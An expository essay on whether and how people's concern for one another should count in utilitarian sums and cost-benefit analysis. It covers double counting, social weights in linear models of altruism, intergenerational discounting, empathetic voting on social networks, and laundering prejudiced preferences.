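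A utilitarian might reply that the sum only reflects that the Nazi wants this and will be disappointed if he doesn't get it, without endorsing his view. Dworkin thought this reply was too quick. If utilitarianism is a theory of justice, it implies that the Nazi's theory is false and that officials should oppose it, so they cannot also have a duty to satisfy his preference as energetically as any other. Dworkin's one exception was a theory about how to choose a constitution, which could count the Nazi's preference among constitutions equally with everyone else's because it would not itself compete with them as an account of justice.

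This argument works best against desires about how much people should count. The swimmer's neighbour can want the swimmer to have a pool without having any view about whether officials should give the swimmer's preferences extra weight, just as a parent can want a child to get a job without thinking the child deserves it more than the other applicants. Dworkin extended the argument to people who favour Sarah merely out of affection, because he thought their preferences also undermine the equal treatment that utilitarianism is meant to provide. Undermining equal treatment may be a reason to remove or discount such desires, but it isn't a counting error.

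### One number for each person

Decision theory supports Hart on the arithmetic. In expected utility theory, a person assigns utility to a whole outcome, not to its parts. Suppose each of two spouses values their own happy life at 10 and the other's at 11. Each then assigns a utility of 21 to the outcome in which both live happily. The total of 42 includes each spouse's utility once, although splitting it into four numbers makes it look as if each life is counted twice.

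Double counting would require an extra step. In the opening example, the job gave the child a total utility of about 10.42 and the parent about 2.08, or 12.5 together. The parent's 2.08 consists entirely of concern for the child, so adding a further 2 because "the parent also cares" would count the same desire again.

However, the reply from decision theory doesn't determine how large each person's number should be. In a family of five where each member's utility is the number of family members alive, saving all five raises the sum by 25. Saving 24 people who care only about their own survival, and who each value it at 1, raises the sum by 24. To maximize the sum, we should therefore save the family instead of the 24, even though everyone values their own life equally and the sum includes each person's utility exactly once.

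These numbers mean nothing until someone puts them on a common scale, and in this case the choice of scale removes the problem. If each person's utility runs from 0 to 1, each family member puts a fifth of a point on each of the five lives, so each life is worth one point in total, the same as a loner's. But suppose one member stops caring about the rest of the family and puts the whole point on their own life. That life is now worth 1.8 points, and each of the other four is worth 0.8. The selfish member gains influence because the others still care about them, even though no one has counted anything twice.

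### Counting the benefit but not the cost

In cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, including altruism can lead to an arithmetic mistake. Suppose a project gives Ann a benefit worth 100 and costs her 110. Bob wants Ann to get what she wants, and values her net gain at 0.4 times what it is worth to her. An analyst asks Bob what Ann's benefit is worth to him, and he says 40. The analyst adds this to Ann's 100, subtracts the cost of 110, and reports a gain of 30.

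But Ann is worse off by 10. If Bob cares about her benefit because he cares about her, then he also cares about her bill, which is worth −44 to him. His concern adds 40 − 44 = −4, so the total is a loss of 14. When the same person receives the benefit and bears the cost, other people's satisfaction-directed concern can make a loss larger, but it cannot turn the loss into a gain as long as their concern is kind.

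Bergstrom (2004), in *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society*, makes the same point with two friends considering a larger flat, which has a study for Alice and a lounge for Bob. Each would pay $100 a month for their own room and another $50 for the other to have theirs. The benefits seem to total $300 and the extra rent is $250, so the friends should apparently move. But if they split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 to them and also sees the other get a bad deal. Both are worse off than if they had stayed.

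The mistake can be large when a programme affects many people. Bergstrom discusses a survey by Viscusi, Magat and Forrest in Greensboro, North Carolina. On average, people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves alone, and about six times as much to reduce it for the whole country. Even if people overstate their altruism in surveys, an analyst who adds such amounts to the benefits, but adds nothing for what everyone else will have to pay, could justify a very expensive programme.

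Economists have disagreed about what to do with these amounts. As Mori explains, Paul Milgrom argued in 1993 that including one person's concern for another's consumption counts that consumption twice. He wanted to add up only private valuations, meaning what people would pay for their own sake. Michael Hanemann replied that valuations motivated by altruism are just as legitimate. Both are partly right. Bob's concern for Ann is a real desire, and the analyst's error was to include only half of it. Leaving it out gives the right verdict on Ann's project, −10 rather than −14, but only because the missing half and the included half have almost the same size and the same source.

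Bergstrom gives a more precise defence of private valuations. A person's private utility depends on their own consumption and on public goods such as parks. Someone is purely altruistic if their total utility depends only on everyone's private utilities, rises with their own, and never falls when another person's rises. Under reasonable conditions, systems in which people care about each other's total utilities can also be written in this form. Suppose that people's private valuations of a project add up to more than it costs. Then charging each person less than their private valuation can cover the cost. Everyone's private utility rises, so everyone's total utility rises too. We can therefore tell that the project can make everyone better off without measuring anyone's altruism.

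The proof assumes people are kind or indifferent to each other, because a spiteful person could be worse off when everyone else gains. It also shows only that some way of sharing the cost benefits everyone, and the government may choose a different one. Some projects that fail the test could still benefit everyone. Suppose a thousand well-off people each value a dollar in the hands of the poor at one cent. None of them would give a dollar alone. But if a tax takes a dollar from each and $950 reaches the poor, each taxpayer gets $9.50 of satisfaction for a dollar. Everyone is better off, even though the private valuations add up to −$50.

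### When Bob cares only about Ann's safety

The argument for ignoring altruism assumes that Bob cares about Ann's bill as well as her benefit. If his concern is outcome-directed, he may care only about the benefit. Suppose the project makes Ann's car safer, and Bob wants her to be safe but doesn't mind what she spends. Then no −44 offsets his 40, and the total of 30 is correct.

We can check this by asking whether Bob and Ann could agree to share the cost. If Bob pays $20 and Ann pays $90, Ann gains $10 and Bob gets something he values at $40 for $20, so both are better off. If Bob's concern is instead for Ann's satisfaction, no such deal exists. Each dollar he contributes gives him only 40 cents' worth of satisfaction through Ann, and he has to contribute at least $10 before she gains anything.

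Most people who care about someone's safety probably also care, somewhat less, about that person's money. Suppose a safety measure is worth 100 to Ann but costs her 110, and Bob gives her safety a weight of 0.4 and her money a weight of 0.1. His concern adds 40 − 11 = 29 to her net loss of 10, so the total is 19. Michael Jones-Lee reached a similar conclusion in work that Bergstrom describes. He found that when concern for others is focused on safety, the right measure of benefit lies between the sum of private valuations and the sum that includes all the altruism. Jones-Lee also found that one kind of paternalistic concern can be left out entirely, so a desire doesn't count just because it is directed at an outcome.

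We cannot separate these cases by asking people only what they would pay for a public programme. Per-Olov Johansson suggested asking what people would pay if everyone else had to pay a tax equal to their own private valuation. The tax would cancel everyone else's net gain, so a respondent who cares only about others' satisfaction would have no reason to add anything for them. A respondent who wants others to be safe whatever it costs them would still add something, an amount that private valuations leave out.

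In Ann's case, the total of 30 also doesn't show the conflict between her and Bob. If she has to pay the whole 110, she loses 10 and Bob gets what he wants, but the project still counts as an improvement by the sum. If Bob's concern were satisfaction-directed, he would never want her to make that purchase. Mori describes a model by Eden and Piacquadio (2026) in which each person's utility is the sum of a part about their own consumption and a part about everyone's, which can be paternalistic. They show that if a social objective rises with every person's utility, the parts about everyone's consumption determine nearly all of it.

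### When everyone receives the same concern

Even satisfaction-directed concern can change the result if the benefit and the cost fall on different people. Suppose Ann gets the 100, but a stranger called Carl pays the 110. Bob still values Ann's gains at 0.4 times their value to her and doesn't care about Carl. The correct total, including 40 for Bob's concern, is now 140 − 110 = 30, although the private valuations sum to −10. If Bob cared about Carl as much as about Ann, the total would be −14 again.

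What matters is therefore how much concern each person receives. The linear model makes this exact. A person's social weight consists of 1 for their own utility, plus whatever their utility adds to the sum through the people who care about them. If *s*ⱼ is person *j*'s social weight and *A*ᵢⱼ is person *i*'s concern coefficient for *j*, then

*s*ⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ *A*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ.

Suppose that nobody's concern is hostile and that, for every person, the coefficients others have for them add up to the same number *k*, which is between 0 and 1. Then everyone's social weight is *s* = 1/(1 − *k*). Every personal utility is multiplied by the same amount, so the sum of total utilities ranks options the same way as the sum of personal utilities. In the opening example, the parent and child each have a coefficient of 0.2 for the other, so *k* = 0.2 and both social weights are 1.25. The job was worth 10 to the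 child, so it adds 12.5 to the sum of total utilities.

The condition depends only on how much concern each person receives. Suppose Ann has a coefficient of 0.2 for both Bob and Carl, Bob has 0.2 for Ann, and Carl cares about nobody. Each of them receives 0.2, so all three social weights are 1.25, although Ann gives twice as much as Bob and Carl gives nothing. The condition is also necessary, because the same *s* can satisfy the equation for every person only if everyone receives the same total. When the totals differ, some people's lives count for more than others', which will change some choices.

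Whether people receive equal concern depends on the normalisation, because the size of a coefficient depends on the units. Anyone using this result to avoid measuring altruism has to choose the scales first, and has to know at least that nobody receives much more concern than anyone else.

### Parents and children

Families seem to satisfy this condition across time, since nearly everyone has parents who loved them. In *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, Eden (2024) asks whether parents' concern for their children gives us an extra reason to care about the future, for instance in climate policy.

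In an example with two generations of equal size, parents count their children's personal utility at 0.5, and the social objective adds up everyone's total utility without discounting. The parents' own lives then have a weight of 1, and the children's lives have a weight of 1.5. Altruism appears to favour the future here because the example leaves out the grandparents. If we include them, with the same concern for their own children, the weights are 1 for the grandparents and 1.5 for both later generations, so altruism no longer gives children more weight than their parents.

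Eden extends this to an infinite past and future. Let *N*ₜ be the size of generation *t* and *u*ₜ be the personal utility each member gets from consumption. Each person puts weight ψₖ on the personal utility of each descendant *k* generations later, with ψ₀ = 1 for themselves. Negative *k* refers to ancestors. The objective adds up everyone's total utility, dividing the contribution of generation *t* by (1 + ρ)ᵗ, where ρ is the discount rate on later generations.

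Now collect all the weight that falls on generation *t*. The generation *k* steps earlier adds ψₖ for each member of generation *t*, and the objective discounts that earlier generation less, by a factor of (1 + ρ)ᵏ. The weight per person is therefore

(ψ₀ + ψ₁(1 + ρ) + ψ₂(1 + ρ)² + …) / (1 + ρ)ᵗ,

with similar terms for concern that runs from children to parents. The top line is the same for every generation, so dividing by it changes no ranking. What remains is the sum of personal utilities, discounted at ρ, as if nobody cared about their family at all. The formula also covers satisfaction-directed concern. If each parent counts each child's total utility at β, then ψₖ = βᵏ.

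The result holds only if the top line is finite. With ψₖ = βᵏ, β(1 + ρ) must be below 1, so the objective must not discount future generations too steeply. If it does, the calculation works only if there was a first generation. Many generations after the first, each generation then counts about β times as much as the one before, whatever ρ is, so altruism determines the discount rate instead of dropping out of it.

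The formula also assumes that how much parents love each child doesn't depend on how many children they have. If parents with more children love each one less, a child with few siblings receives more concern than a child with many. Eden proves that this makes no difference as long as population growth is constant, since everyone then has the same number of siblings, cousins and so on. But when growth is slowing, later generations have fewer siblings and so get somewhat more weight.

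Eden estimates how much this matters, using data and projections for world population, a β of 0.067 per 25-year generation, and a moderate decline in love per child as families grow. If the objective does not discount, ignoring altruism makes the yearly discount rate wrong by at most 0.01 percentage points over the next thousand years. If it discounts by 10% a year, the error is at most 0.15 points. These figures may be overestimates, because the calculation leaves out children's concern for their parents, which has the opposite effect.

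All this depends on including past generations in the sum. If they are left out, the people alive now are like the parents in the two-generation example, and altruism does favour their children. Over a 25-year horizon, ignoring this altruism would then make the discount rate too high by about a quarter of a percentage point without discounting, and by about two points with discounting of 10% a year. The error shrinks over longer horizons.

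If utility is measured by satisfied desires, the dead have to be included, since a grandmother's wish for her grandchildren to do well can come true after her death. If utility depends on experience, nothing that happens after her death can affect her. Even then, Eden argues, a planner who could commit in advance would choose a plan that took her hopes into account, because she could enjoy looking forward to the outcome. Later generations would then have to carry out the plan.

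Eden suggests that the debate about whether to include altruism may therefore not be very important. That seems right for discounting. But the model compares futures with the same population and gives everyone in a generation the same consumption and number of children. It shows that being born later does not make a person much more or less loved. A system that divides resources among living people would also need evidence that people born in the same year are equally loved, which the model doesn't provide.

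### Altruists in a market

Mori mentions another result, by Dufwenberg and colleagues (2011), on when altruism makes no difference. It concerns competitive markets, and its main condition is separability, which means that how a person ranks bundles of goods for their own use must not depend on what anyone else has. Someone who meets this condition and cannot affect prices will buy the same things for themselves as a selfish person with the same ranking. They still care about others, but nothing they buy for their own use will change what others get. Envy can break the condition, for example if a neighbour's new car makes me want a better one.

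Under separability, prices and purchases are therefore the same as they would be among selfish people, so watching what people buy cannot reveal their altruism. But the outcome may not be as good by the altruists' own standards. The thousand well-off people in the tax example could shop exactly as selfish people do, even though each would prefer that they all paid the tax.

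## Who gains and who loses influence when every concern is counted?

When some people receive more concern than others, adding up total utilities gives their lives more weight. For two people, the weights follow from the solution for the child and the parent. Adding *U*₁ and *U*₂ gives

*U*₁ + *U*₂ = [(1 + *b*)*p*₁ + (1 + *a*)*p*₂] / (1 − *ab*).

The ratio of the child's social weight to the parent's is therefore (1 + *b*)/(1 + *a*). Here *b* is the parent's concern for the child and *a* is the child's concern for the parent, so each person gains influence relative to the other from the other's concern for them.

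Suppose an altruist cares half as much about a selfish person's benefit as about their own, while the selfish person cares only about their own. When their desires are added up, the altruist's benefit has a weight of 1 and the selfish person's has a weight of 1.5. If only one of them can have a free week in a holiday cottage, and it is worth 14 to the altruist and 10 to the selfish person, the selfish person gets it because 10 times 1.5 is 15, which is more than 14.

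Caring about someone can still increase your influence relative to third parties if that person cares about you. Suppose Ann has a coefficient of 0.3 for Bob, who cares about nobody, and a loner neither gives nor receives concern. Bob's weight is 1.3, and Ann and the loner each have a weight of 1. If Bob starts to care about Ann equally, his weight and Ann's both rise to 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43. Bob gains influence relative to the loner because he now wants Ann to be satisfied, and her satisfaction depends partly on how well his own life goes.

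Large differences in concern can produce results that look wrong even when everyone agrees to them. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* uses a simpler model, in which people care only about each other's personal utility. Two parents consider buying a toy that would raise their child's personal utility by 10 and lower each of theirs by 9. The parents don't care about each other, but each counts the child's personal utility as fully as their own, and the child is selfish. Each parent's total utility would rise by 1 and the child's by 10, so all three want the toy, although their personal utilities would fall by 8 in total. Adding up total utilities counts the child's personal utility three times and each parent's once, so the child's gain counts as 30 and the parents' losses as 18.

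The primer also considers a hundred admirers who each care about a celebrity's life as much as their own, while the celebrity has a coefficient of 0.01 for each of them. A policy would give the celebrity 1 unit of personal utility and take 1 unit from every admirer. Each admirer loses 1 personally and gains 1 from caring about the celebrity, while the celebrity gains 1 personally and loses a hundred times 0.01 from caring about the admirers, so everyone is indifferent. The sum of personal utilities falls by 99, but the sum of total utilities doesn't change, because the celebrity's personal utility has a weight of 101 in that sum and each admirer's has a weight of 1.01. The primer concludes that a social planner should clearly reject this policy.

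If nobody cares about anyone else more than about themselves, such cases can arise only when at least two people personally lose. A single loser would agree to the change only if they valued the others' gains at least as much as their own loss, and since they count those gains at no more than their full size, the gains must be at least as large as the loss. Such cases also cannot arise if one of the people affected cares about everyone equally, because that person's total utility is the sum of personal utilities and they would refuse any change that lowered it.

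Enough hostility can reduce someone's weight to zero. This happens if ten people, each with a weight of 1, have a coefficient of −0.1 for someone whom nobody else cares about. An eleventh person like them makes the weight negative, and the sum then rises whenever the disliked person's life gets worse.

### The effect of rescaling

All these weights depend on how we put people's utilities on a common scale. A coefficient of 0.5 means that the altruist would accept a loss of 1 to give the other person a gain of 2, but it doesn't determine how much the altruist's preferences as a whole should count against anybody else's. Without rescaling, someone who starts to care about others has a wider range of utilities than before and so adds more to the sum.

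One alternative is the rule from the models of shares, in which each person's weights must sum to 1. An altruist who puts 0.5 on the selfish person's utility has 0.5 left for their own life. The social weights become 0.5 for the altruist's life and 1.5 for the selfish person's, so the selfish person's life counts three times as much, compared with one and a half times before. Part of this change comes from a difference in preferences, because this altruist cares about the two lives equally, while the first altruist cared half as much about the other person's life as about their own. But rescaling can also reduce altruists' influence when their preferences stay the same.

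The table below shows this for the original altruist and for the two friends with mutual concern of 0.3. Its figures apply when everyone's personal utility runs from 0 to 1, these utilities vary independently and to the same extent, and any combination of them is possible.

| Rule | Altruist and selfish person | Each friend and the loner |
|---|---|---|
| No rescaling | 1 and 1.5 | 1.43 and 1 |
| Equal variance for everyone | 0.89 and 1.45 | 1.25 and 1 |
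| Worst option at 0, best at 1 | 0.67 and 1.33 | 1 and 1 |

Under the last rule, the weights sum to the number of people, so any weight the selfish person gains comes from the altruist. The friends get back from each other the weight they gave away.

But this equality between the friends and the loner depends on the options. Suppose all three compete for a single prize that each would value equally. On a scale from 0 to 1, each friend assigns 1 to winning, 0.3 to the other friend's winning and 0 to the loner's winning. A friend's victory then scores 1.3 and the loner's scores 1. Because no option gives both friends the prize, their concern for each other doesn't widen the range of their utilities, so rescaling doesn't reduce the weight of that concern. Mori therefore warns that relative utilitarianism, like other methods that draw on people's concern for each other, could give more weight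 to someone with many friends or a large family.

Mori also notes that rescaling makes the comparison between two people depend on how much a third person cares about others. Suppose Carl has a coefficient of 0.2 for Ann and none for Bob, and any combination of outcomes is again possible. Carl's utilities span a range of 1.2, so after rescaling he adds 0.2/1.2, or about 0.17, to Ann's weight. If he then falls in love with Dora and counts her life as much as his own, his utilities span 2.2 and he adds only about 0.09 to Ann's weight. Ann loses almost half of her advantage over Bob, although Carl's feelings about both of them haven't changed.

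### The generous sibling

Suppose there are five siblings. Four of them have a coefficient of 0.1 for each of the others, and the fifth, Primus, has a coefficient of 0.2 for each of the others. If *s* is Primus's social weight and *t* is the weight of each other sibling, then

*s* = 1 + 4 × 0.1*t*

*t* = 1 + 0.2*s* + 3 × 0.1*t*,

which gives *s* ≈ 1.77 and *t* ≈ 1.94. The most generous sibling has the least influence in the family.

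If Primus cared no more than the others do, all five would have a weight of 1.67. Primus's extra concern raises Primus's own weight a little and the siblings' weights by more, so Primus gains influence relative to an outsider whose weight is 1. If we instead score everyone's worst option as 0 and best as 1, and any combination of personal outcomes is possible, Primus's weight falls from 1 to 0.83 while each sibling's rises to 1.04, so Primus loses influence relative to both the siblings and the outsider.

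The other siblings also end up giving Primus's personal utility slightly less weight than one another's, even though each of them has the same coefficient for everyone. A unit of personal utility for Tertius adds 0.176 to Secundus's total utility, whereas a unit for Primus adds only 0.161. This is because helping Tertius pleases Primus more than helping Primus pleases Tertius, and Secundus wants both of them to be pleased.

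We could prevent this by letting people care only about each other's personal utility. Secundus would then value a unit for Primus and a unit for Tertius at exactly 0.1 each. But Primus's weight in the sum would still be 1.4, while the others would each have 1.5, because Primus adds 0.2 to each sibling's weight and gets only 0.1 from each.

These gaps are small, but they can decide close cases. Suppose the family has one concert ticket, worth 10 to Primus and 9.5 to Secundus. Secundus gets the ticket either way, by 18.4 to 17.7 with concern for total utilities and by 14.25 to 14 with concern only for personal utilities.

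### Is this unfair to altruists?

Primus seems to be penalized for kindness. The more selfish people are, the better they do relative to those who care about them. The ideal position is to be perfectly selfish and surrounded by altruists, because they will all try to help and the selfish person doesn't have to do anything in return.

One reply is that nobody is penalising Primus, because Primus wants the siblings to do well and is therefore satisfied to some extent when the group helps them. A group that wants to satisfy its members as much as possible should take this into account. On this view, counting only personal utilities fails to respect what people want, which includes their desires for their friends.

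The reply is right about what the sum measures, but it may suggest that Primus is happy with the result. Primus's total utility is 11.3 if Primus has the ticket and 3.1 if Secundus does, so Primus would much rather have it. Secundus gets the ticket because Secundus would lose more by missing out (8.7) than Primus would (8.2). Primus's concern for Secundus reduces Primus's loss, but not enough to make Primus willing to give up the ticket.

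Whether that is fair depends partly on what the sum is for. If its purpose is to satisfy preferences, however people came to have them, a smaller loss should count for less. If we instead think of utilitarianism as a coalition that people join for mutual benefit, we have to ask what its rules would encourage people to do.

Suppose a coalition averages its shared utility function with that of each newcomer. If three selfish people join one after another, the first two get a quarter of the influence each and the third gets half, so everyone wants to join last. Taking a fresh average over all the members removes this incentive by giving each a third. But suppose the third person had already come to care about the other two before joining, with half their weight on their own life and a quarter on each of the others'. After averaging, their life has only a sixth of the total weight, and the other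 two have five twelfths each. Anyone who expected this would have a reason to put off becoming an altruist until after joining.

One objection is that incentives belong in a theory of how to make decisions and shouldn't change our account of what people want. If people choose to care about others as a strategy for forming coalitions, it makes sense to reward the strategy. It is less clear why we should reward people who care about others for those others' sake, since the coalition can partly satisfy them by doing what the others want. This distinction is hard to apply to human beings, because their concern for others may have evolved through a process somewhat like bargaining that already adjusted for the danger of exploitation. It also matters whether the coalition counts people's present desires or the ones they would have on reflection.

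People can have an incentive to lie if a machine asks how much they care about each other and uses their answers without checking them. Suppose two people each have a coefficient of 0.5 for the other. Each wants the machine to give the other's life half the weight of their own, but honest answers lead it to weight them equally. If one stays honest, the other can get exactly the weights they want by pretending to be mildly spiteful and reporting −0.25, because (1 − 0.25)/(1 + 0.5) = 0.5. If both keep adjusting their answers, the reports approach −1, where the formula for total utility divides by zero. If the machine rejects negative answers, both will report 0, and it will add personal utilities.

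A system that inferred concern from behaviour would be harder to fool, but people would have a reason to behave less kindly while being monitored. This is a good reason to be careful about how a system learns people's concerns. It doesn't show that the weights misrepresent what the siblings want.

Altruists can also protect themselves by reciprocating. In repeated games, a fairly good strategy is to care about others as much as they care about you, plus a little more. If the four siblings matched Primus's 0.2 but kept their coefficients of 0.1 for each other, Primus's weight would be 2.78 and theirs would be 2.22. Generosity would increase Primus's influence because four people would return it. However, two people who both followed this rule would keep raising their coefficients. If they care about each other's total utilities, they have to stop before the coefficients reach 1, where the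 solution stops being unique.

### How influence moves through a network

In larger groups, concern can carry influence to people who receive little of it directly. Salehi-Abari and colleagues illustrate this with four people choosing between three options, which we can call X, Y and Z. Everyone gets 2 from their first choice, 1 from their second and 0 from their last:

- Person 1 prefers X to Y to Z. They put 0.4 of their weight on themselves, 0.2 on person 2 and 0.4 on person 3.
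- Person 2 prefers X to Z to Y. They put 0.2 on themselves, 0.1 on person 1 and 0.7 on person 3.
- Person 3 prefers Y to X to Z. They put 0.2 on themselves, 0.2 on person 1 and 0.6 on person 4.
- Person 4 prefers Z to Y to X. They put 0.8 on themselves and 0.2 on person 3.

A different option wins in each of three cases: when we ignore empathy, when people care about each other's personal utility (the local model), and when they care about each other's total utility (the global model).

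| | No empathy | Local empathy | Global empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of person 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| Weight of person 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.27 |
| Weight of person 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| Weight of person 4 | 1 | 1.4 | 2.36 |
| Score of X | **5** | 3.7 | 2.6235 |
| Score of Y | 4 | **5.1** | 4.3796 |
| Score of Z | 3 | 3.2 | **4.9969** |

(Salehi-Abari and colleagues print 3.3 for X under local empathy, but their weights give 3.7, and Y wins either way.)

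Person 3 has the most weight in the local model because everyone cares about them. Person 3's favourite, Y, wins. In the global model, people who care about person 3 also care about what person 3 wants, which is mostly for person 4 to be satisfied. Person 4 keeps most of their own weight, so much of the group's influence ends up with person 4. Z wins, although it is the last choice of two of the four people. Person 2 gives away as large a share as person 3 but gets little back, and ends up with barely a quarter of an ordinary vote.

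*Empathetic Social Choice on Social Networks* (Salehi-Abari and Boutilier, 2014), an earlier version of the work, reports that the winners are the same if people get utility only from their first choice. It describes the local model as a form of voting in which each person implicitly delegates part of their vote to their neighbours. People have to state only their own preferences and how much they care about each neighbour. The calculation accounts for their neighbours' preferences, so they don't need to know them. Companies in a supply chain, for example, could support each other's interests without revealing their preferences to one another.

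Popular people can gain a lot of influence under these rules. Suppose one person has twenty friends who know only that person, and everyone keeps 0.25 of their weight and divides the other 0.75 equally among their friends. In the local model, the popular person's weight is 15.25 and each friend's is 0.29. In the global model, the popular person passes some of the concern back to the friends, and the weights are about 9.1 and 0.59.

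### What the simulations measured

Salehi-Abari and colleagues tested how often this matters by simulating networks of 1,000 people. They added people one at a time and linked each newcomer to one existing member at random, favouring those who already had many links, so a few people became very popular. Everyone put 0.25 of their weight on themselves and split the rest equally among their neighbours. The main experiment used 2,500 combinations of networks and preferences, in which each person had a random ranking of five options and utility fell by equal steps down the ranking. For each combination, the researchers compared the option with the highest total utility to the option that would have won under a different model of empathy.

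When people had global empathy, ignoring it led to the wrong choice in 51% of runs. The average loss was 22% of the difference between the best option and the worst. When people had local empathy, ignoring it led to the wrong choice in 58% of runs, with an average loss of 28%. Confusing the two kinds of empathy changed the choice in only 12% of runs, with an average loss of about 1%.

The losses are far smaller as a percentage of the best option's total utility, at 1.8% for global empathy and 2.9% for local. But that percentage depends on the arbitrary zero point of each person's scale, so the comparison with the worst option is more informative. That comparison can still overstate the stakes. With 1,000 random rankings, all five options are nearly tied, so a loss of 22% of the gap between the best and worst options is very small.

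The researchers also used real rankings of nine candidates from the Dublin West constituency in the 2002 Irish general election. When only first choices counted, ignoring empathy elected the wrong candidate in 23% of runs under global empathy and 28% under local. Average losses fell to 1.6% and 2.7% of the difference between the best and worst candidates, although the worst run lost about 40%. The researchers assigned the rankings to people in the network at random, so friends were no more likely to agree than strangers. Real friends often agree, so moving influence from one to another probably changes fewer decisions.

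These experiments assumed a lot of empathy, with people putting three quarters of their weight on others. In a further experiment with global empathy, people put three quarters on themselves instead. The average loss from ignoring empathy was then 7%, but ignoring it still changed the choice in 29% of runs. The losses from ignoring global empathy were larger in hierarchical networks, where newcomers cared about established members who often didn't care about them in return. In those networks, the local model was also no longer a good substitute for the global one, presumably because concern kept travelling up the hierarchy and the local model follows it for only one step.

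In the last experiments, the system handed out scarce goods. Each of the 1,000 people wanted one of five kinds of item, and there were 100 of each kind. Someone who got the kind they wanted had a personal utility of 1, and everyone else had 0. To maximise the sum of total utilities, the system gives each kind of item first to the people with the highest social weights. Treating everyone equally instead lost about 8% of that sum on average. The loss was about 18% with eighty kinds of item and correspondingly fewer of each.

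These percentages are losses only if one already accepts that every concern should count. Everyone who wants a particular item wants it equally for themselves, so giving it to a popular person instead of an unpopular one is better only because of what other people want. A person with no friends would also get an item before any of the popular person's twenty friends, because the friendless person keeps a weight of 1 and the friends have 0.59 each.

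## Should desires about others be removed or discounted before adding up?

If adding up total utilities favors popular people too much, we could change what we add up. Laundering means removing or correcting some desires before adding up the rest. Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, argues that utilitarians should try this before they turn to rights. A desire is satisfied both when a starving person gets food and when a sadist gets to hurt someone, and we cannot tell the two cases apart from utility numbers alone. The usual response is to give the victim a right that holds regardless of the sum. Goodin thinks this gives up on utility too soon, because preferences involve more than numbers and rankings, and we might be able to clean up the "dirty" ones first.

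Suppose a woman wants to wear a headscarf, which is worth 1 to her. Ten neighbours would rather she didn't, and each of them minds by 0.2. Six of them dislike her religion. The other four wish her well but believe the scarf oppresses her. There are four main policies for desires like theirs:

- **Keep everything.** The total is 1 − 2 = −1, so she should not wear it.
- **Keep only personal desires.** The total is 1.
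- **Drop only hostile desires.** The total is 1 if all ten neighbours are hostile, but 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 if the four well-wishers are not.
- **Discount desires about others.** If they count at a quarter of their strength, the total is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The last three policies all let her wear it. But with twice as many neighbours of each kind, the total would be −0.6 if we dropped only the six-tenths who dislike her religion, and 0 if we used discounting. Only the second policy would still clearly favour her.

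### The case for keeping everything

The simplest argument for counting desires about others in full is that they are part of what people want. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, points out that the concept of utility places no limits on what a person can care about. Economists usually assume that people care only about themselves, which makes the analysis easier. Manski wants them to study social objectives that express people's actual preferences, including their views about equality. He quotes Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness, who reviewed the experimental evidence on such preferences. If people are altruistic or dislike inequality, Fehr and Charness see little sense in computing the best policy as if everyone cared only about their own consumption. They ask whether economics isn't "built on a deep commitment to respect individuals' preferences".

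Collective decisions may also be the only way to fulfill desires about society as a whole. Like the altruists in a market, people who care about equality can make the same private choices as people who don't, as Manski shows. If a collective ranking then leaves out their desire for equality, that desire has no influence at all.

Counting these desires takes care because people mean different things by equality. Manski gives the example of a treatment that works better for some groups than for others. Giving it to every group at the same rate would leave their health unequal, so equalizing their health would require different rates. Two people who both want "health equity" could therefore want conflicting policies.

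A harder problem is that keeping every desire includes keeping desires for more inequality or for discrimination against a minority. The philosopher R. M. Hare accepted this. He conceded that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were strong enough to outweigh all the suffering involved, it ought to be satisfied, but he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had a desire that strong. He argued that our moral intuitions come from ordinary life and that we shouldn't trust them in fantastic cases.

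Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, replies that the desires don't have to be strong if enough people have them. If expelling a minority adds 0.01 for each persecutor and subtracts 100 for each victim, it raises the sum once there are more than 10,000 persecutors per victim. Prejudice could also change the outcome of much more ordinary decisions, such as how many immigrants to admit. Hare added that in practice it is better to encourage people to give up harmful desires. Chang answers that we would oppose genocide even if we knew nobody's prejudices could change.

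Dworkin argues that utilitarians cannot consistently count preferences based on rival moral theories. Chang disagrees, because a utilitarian can think a theory false, argue against it, and still count the wishes of the people who believe it. But a utilitarian who does this has to ask how many people hold a view and how strongly, even if the view makes no sense. Counting these preferences also seems to misunderstand what those people want. Liking bananas doesn't depend on being right about anything, but someone who supports a tax because it is fair usually wouldn't want it if it turned out to be unfair.

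### The case for keeping only personal desires

Manski also quotes the economist Marc Fleurbaey on why economists and political philosophers usually ignore altruism and jealousy. They don't want a person's share of resources to depend on how many people like or dislike them.

This can be a problem even if nobody dislikes anyone. Chang describes a white man who takes some pleasure in the success of black people but more in the success of other whites, with whom he identifies more easily. Suppose a town has 90 people in one group and 10 in another. Everyone gives a weight of 1 to their own personal utility, 0.02 to that of each other member of their group, and 0.01 to that of each member of the other group. In a sum of total utilities, each majority member's personal utility then has a weight of 1 + 89 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.01 = 2.88, while each minority member's has a weight of 1 + 9 × 0.02 + 90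 × 0.01 = 2.08. A majority member's personal utility counts for 38% more, even though both groups are equally partial. Counting only personal desires removes this advantage.

The economist Ng comes close to this policy, but he would still count the feelings people have about others. If Ann enjoys seeing Bob do well, her enjoyment is part of her own welfare. If she wants Bob to do well beyond any effect on her own welfare, Ng calls this "non-affective" altruism and argues that social evaluation should ignore it, along with non-affective malice. However, Chang discusses an example by Bernard Williams in which a prejudiced majority finds it very disagreeable even to know that a minority is present. Ng's rule would count the majority's discomfort because it is a real feeling, even though it comes from prejudice.

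### How sovereignty leads to personal utilities

Mori reaches the second policy from a different starting point, the principle that people should decide matters that affect only themselves. Individual sovereignty requires the collective choice to follow a person's preference when two options differ only in what happens to that person. The options can be gambles, as long as the probabilities of what happens to everyone else, taken together, are the same in both.

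Mori also assumes that the collective ranking obeys expected utility theory, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that each person's preferences are separable. Separability means that people may care about their own outcome and about other people's, but not about how the two are correlated. Ann can care a great deal about Bob and Carl, and even about whether Bob and Carl end up equal, but not about whether her own good luck coincides with theirs. Her utility is then the sum of a personal part and a part about others. The linear model of concern fits this description because, once we solve the loop, each person's total utility is a weighted sum of everyone's personal utilities.

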